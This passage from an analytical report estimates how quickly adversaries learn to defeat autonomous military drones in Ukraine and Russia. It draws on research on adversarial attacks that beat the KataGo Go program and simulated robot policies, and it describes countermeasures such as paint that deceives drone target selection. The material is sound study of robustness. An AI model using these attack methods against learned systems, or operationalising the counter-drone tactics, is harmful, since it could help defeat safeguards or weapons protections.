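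The available counts do not settle the matter. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, before the paint was common. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, or about 110 a day. This heavy use suggests that Ukraine still found the drone worthwhile three months after the stripes appeared. But the two figures cannot be combined into a success rate, because the May figure counts only strikes located from footage, and may include other drones, while the later one counts launches.

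Militarnyi's *American Hornet* says that Russian specialists have collected and examined many Hornet wrecks. Euromaidan Press reports that they have reverse-engineered the hardware, but that the drone's advantage lies in its proprietary software. If so, they can copy the aircraft without knowing what would deceive it.

A July 2026 Newsbash report disputes this. It quoted Yuri Knutov, a Russian air-defence commentator, who said that jamming had forced a Hornet to land undamaged and that engineers had found its target-selection software. He also said the software allowed attacks on ambulances, an accusation with clear propaganda value. He offered no proof of any of these claims. The landing is plausible, but it is not good evidence that Russia can run or test the Hornet's network.

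| System | First use | Capture or analysis | Reported counter | Measured fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 with machine vision | Mid to late 2023 | Not dated | Nets, shelters, leaving the gun | None published |
| V2U | February 2025 | Inspected by mid-May 2025, analysis published 9 June | Interceptor drones | None published |
| Molniya with target selection | By July 2026 | Debris analysed after the strike of 6 July 2026 | None specific to its software | None published |
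| Hornet | Large-scale use from early 2026 | Many wrecks, dates not given | Striped paint from late May 2026 | None published |

To calculate a lag for the Hornet, an analyst would need to know how often each month it hit painted and unpainted trucks on similar roads with similar defences, and how often an operator had corrected its choice. Without those figures, there is no proof that the paint had failed by September, so the Hornet is not quite a censored case.

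### Experiments on learned policies

In experiments, researchers can attack the same network as often as they like, so they can test things that can't be tested from the battlefield record. The best-known example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, 2022), which describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than the best human players.

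Researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo in a very large number of games. The attacker had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of each position, but not to the network's internal parameters. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it played poorly against ordinary opponents.

The attack led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Finding this weakness took a great deal of computing, but one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

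In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions taken from the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and building a Go program on a different kind of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the same ring.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found the same problem outside board games in *Adversarial Policies*, an earlier experiment with simulated robots. They trained attackers for less than 3 per cent of the time spent training their victims. Some attackers won by moving in strange ways that made the victim stumble, without physically blocking it. Retraining a victim against one attacker protected it from that attacker, but the researchers could then train another that beat it.

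These results show that a policy can perform very well against normal opponents and still have a weakness that remains after several updates. They do not show how many weeks an enemy would need to find and exploit such a weakness in war. The attackers had a working copy of the victim, unlimited attempts and a clear result after every game. An army that has only seen a drone from the ground has none of these. Its method must also work with real paint, in changing light and from whatever angle the drone arrives.

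### Whether learned behaviour is harder to exploit

One argument for a longer lag is that learned behaviour is harder to infer. An engineer could find a magnetic mine's threshold by measuring its needle, but a neural network may contain millions of numbers that mean little individually. The attack at Velykyi Burluk shows that observation may also reveal little. Even the owner may not know which pictures will make the drone fail, so the enemy could not learn this from prisoners or captured manuals.

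The opposing argument is that a learned policy is just as fixed between updates as a mechanical rule. Patt describes software as fluid during development and frozen once deployed. A paint pattern that hides a truck from one drone should usually hide it from every drone with the same network and camera until the owner changes the software.

The second argument is stronger for drones in mass use, because an opponent can exploit a network without understanding it, by finding something that makes it fail and repeating it. The Allies protected ships from the T-5 torpedo for a year before anyone could explain why the noisemaker worked so well, and the Go attackers never had to write down KataGo's rule. Logic that is hard to infer protects a drone best when the enemy sees few such drones and has no working copy to test.

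Official studies recognise the danger but do not measure it. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, covered autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) and again in *Counter Autonomy*, whose executive summary appeared in 2020. The later study covers both defeating an enemy's autonomous systems and protecting American ones. Such studies can help a military decide what to test, but they do not show how long enemies took to defeat countermeasures in combat.

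### Four parts of the lag

The exploitation lag has four stages, in which an opponent meets the system often enough to see a pattern, analyses the pattern, builds a counter and fits that counter widely. The estimates below are inferences from the older cases, the experiments and the incomplete evidence from Ukraine.

| Part of the lag | What could shorten it | What could lengthen it | Likely effect of autonomy |
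|---|---|---|---|
| Enough encounters | Identical software in many drones | Few drones, or a weakness that rarely shows | Shorter in mass use |
| Analysis | A captured drone with a working model aboard | An encrypted or damaged model, or behaviour with several explanations | Shorter with a working model, otherwise longer |
| Building the counter | Paint, nets or a change of habits is enough | Existing jammers no longer work | Depends on the counter |
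| Fitting it widely | Troops can apply it themselves | Every unit needs new equipment | Shorter only for simple counters |

Identical software helps an opponent find weaknesses faster because every encounter with one drone is evidence about all of them. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in May 2025, or about 900 to 1,500 a month. At that rate, a weakness that appeared in one flight in a hundred would appear 9 to 15 times a month. At ten flights a month, it would appear about once in ten months. These figures are best cases for the opponent, who will not see every flight or know why a drone missed.

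Capturing a drone could shorten the analysis far more than capturing a mine did. If engineers can recover a working network from a wreck, they can show it thousands of altered pictures in a laboratory without waiting for another attack. They would be in almost the same position as the researchers who attacked KataGo. If the owner has encrypted the network or the crash has destroyed it, the engineers may learn only which computer it ran on.

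Autonomy could shorten or lengthen the time needed to build a counter. Some counters need no new equipment, since a crew can paint a truck with materials it already has. But removing the V2U's modem made existing jammers useless against it, so Ukraine needed interceptors, which factories had to produce and crews had to learn to fly. In the older cases, building and fitting equipment usually took longer than working out the rule, and a learned policy does not make an interceptor quicker to manufacture.

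Researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry institution that dismantles Russian weapons say an effective counter usually takes four to six months, according to Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026). This is the best current figure for counters that need technical work. It is an expert rule of thumb for Russian weapons in general, given without a list of cases, but it is close to the historical median.

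An opponent will therefore probably need a few weeks to five months to counter a mass-produced drone when a change of paint or habits is enough, and four months or more when the counter needs new equipment. The lower figure of a few weeks assumes that the opponent recovers a working network or finds a weakness by luck. Relying on that figure is risky, since even the first reported use of paint against the Hornet came almost five months after large-scale attacks began.

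### How often the owner changes the software

Remote updates do not directly change how long the enemy needs to find a weakness. They shorten the update interval, which can end the enemy's advantage before it begins. The share of each cycle in which the enemy can exploit the system is:

exploited share = (update interval − exploitation lag) ÷ update interval

If the lag is longer than the interval, the share is zero. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

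| Situation | Lag, weeks | Weeks until the weakness is removed | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every 12 weeks | 6 | 12 | Half |
| Update every 2 weeks, each removing the weakness | 6 | 2 | None |
| Update every 2 weeks, but only every sixth removes it | 6 | 12 | Half |
| Update every 2 weeks, but the enemy adjusts in 1 week | 1 | 2 | Half |

In the first row, the enemy spends six weeks learning to defeat the system and the next six exploiting it. Updating every two weeks prevents this only if each update removes the behaviour that the enemy is learning to exploit. The Go experiments give reason to doubt that updates would do this, because retrained programs kept losing to new forms of the same attack. The last row describes an enemy who already has the people and equipment to respond, as British minesweepers did when Germany reversed its mines' polarity.

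Sending an update may also be the quickest step in updating a system. The US Navy installed software from a major programme on a ship over the air for the first time in the 2023 fiscal year and sent an update a few weeks later. Before sending a fix, however, the owner has to notice the weakness, collect examples, retrain the network and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. Patt told Congress that the Pentagon's security approval for new software could also take months or even years.

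A drone without a radio link cannot receive an update in flight, but this matters little if each drone flies only once and its owner can load new software before launch. The more serious problem is that it cannot send back video to show why it missed. The reconnaissance version of Russia's V2U partly solves this by landing by parachute, so its recordings can be recovered.

The Ukrainian researchers quoted by the Kyiv Independent also say that Russia can modify a weapon again after two or three months. With a lag of four to six months, the formula would give Ukraine no time to exploit any version. Yet Ukraine was still shooting down most Russian drones in 2026. The formula fails here because most modifications do not affect every counter. A new navigation sensor may defeat a jammer, but it does not make the drone harder for an interceptor to hit.
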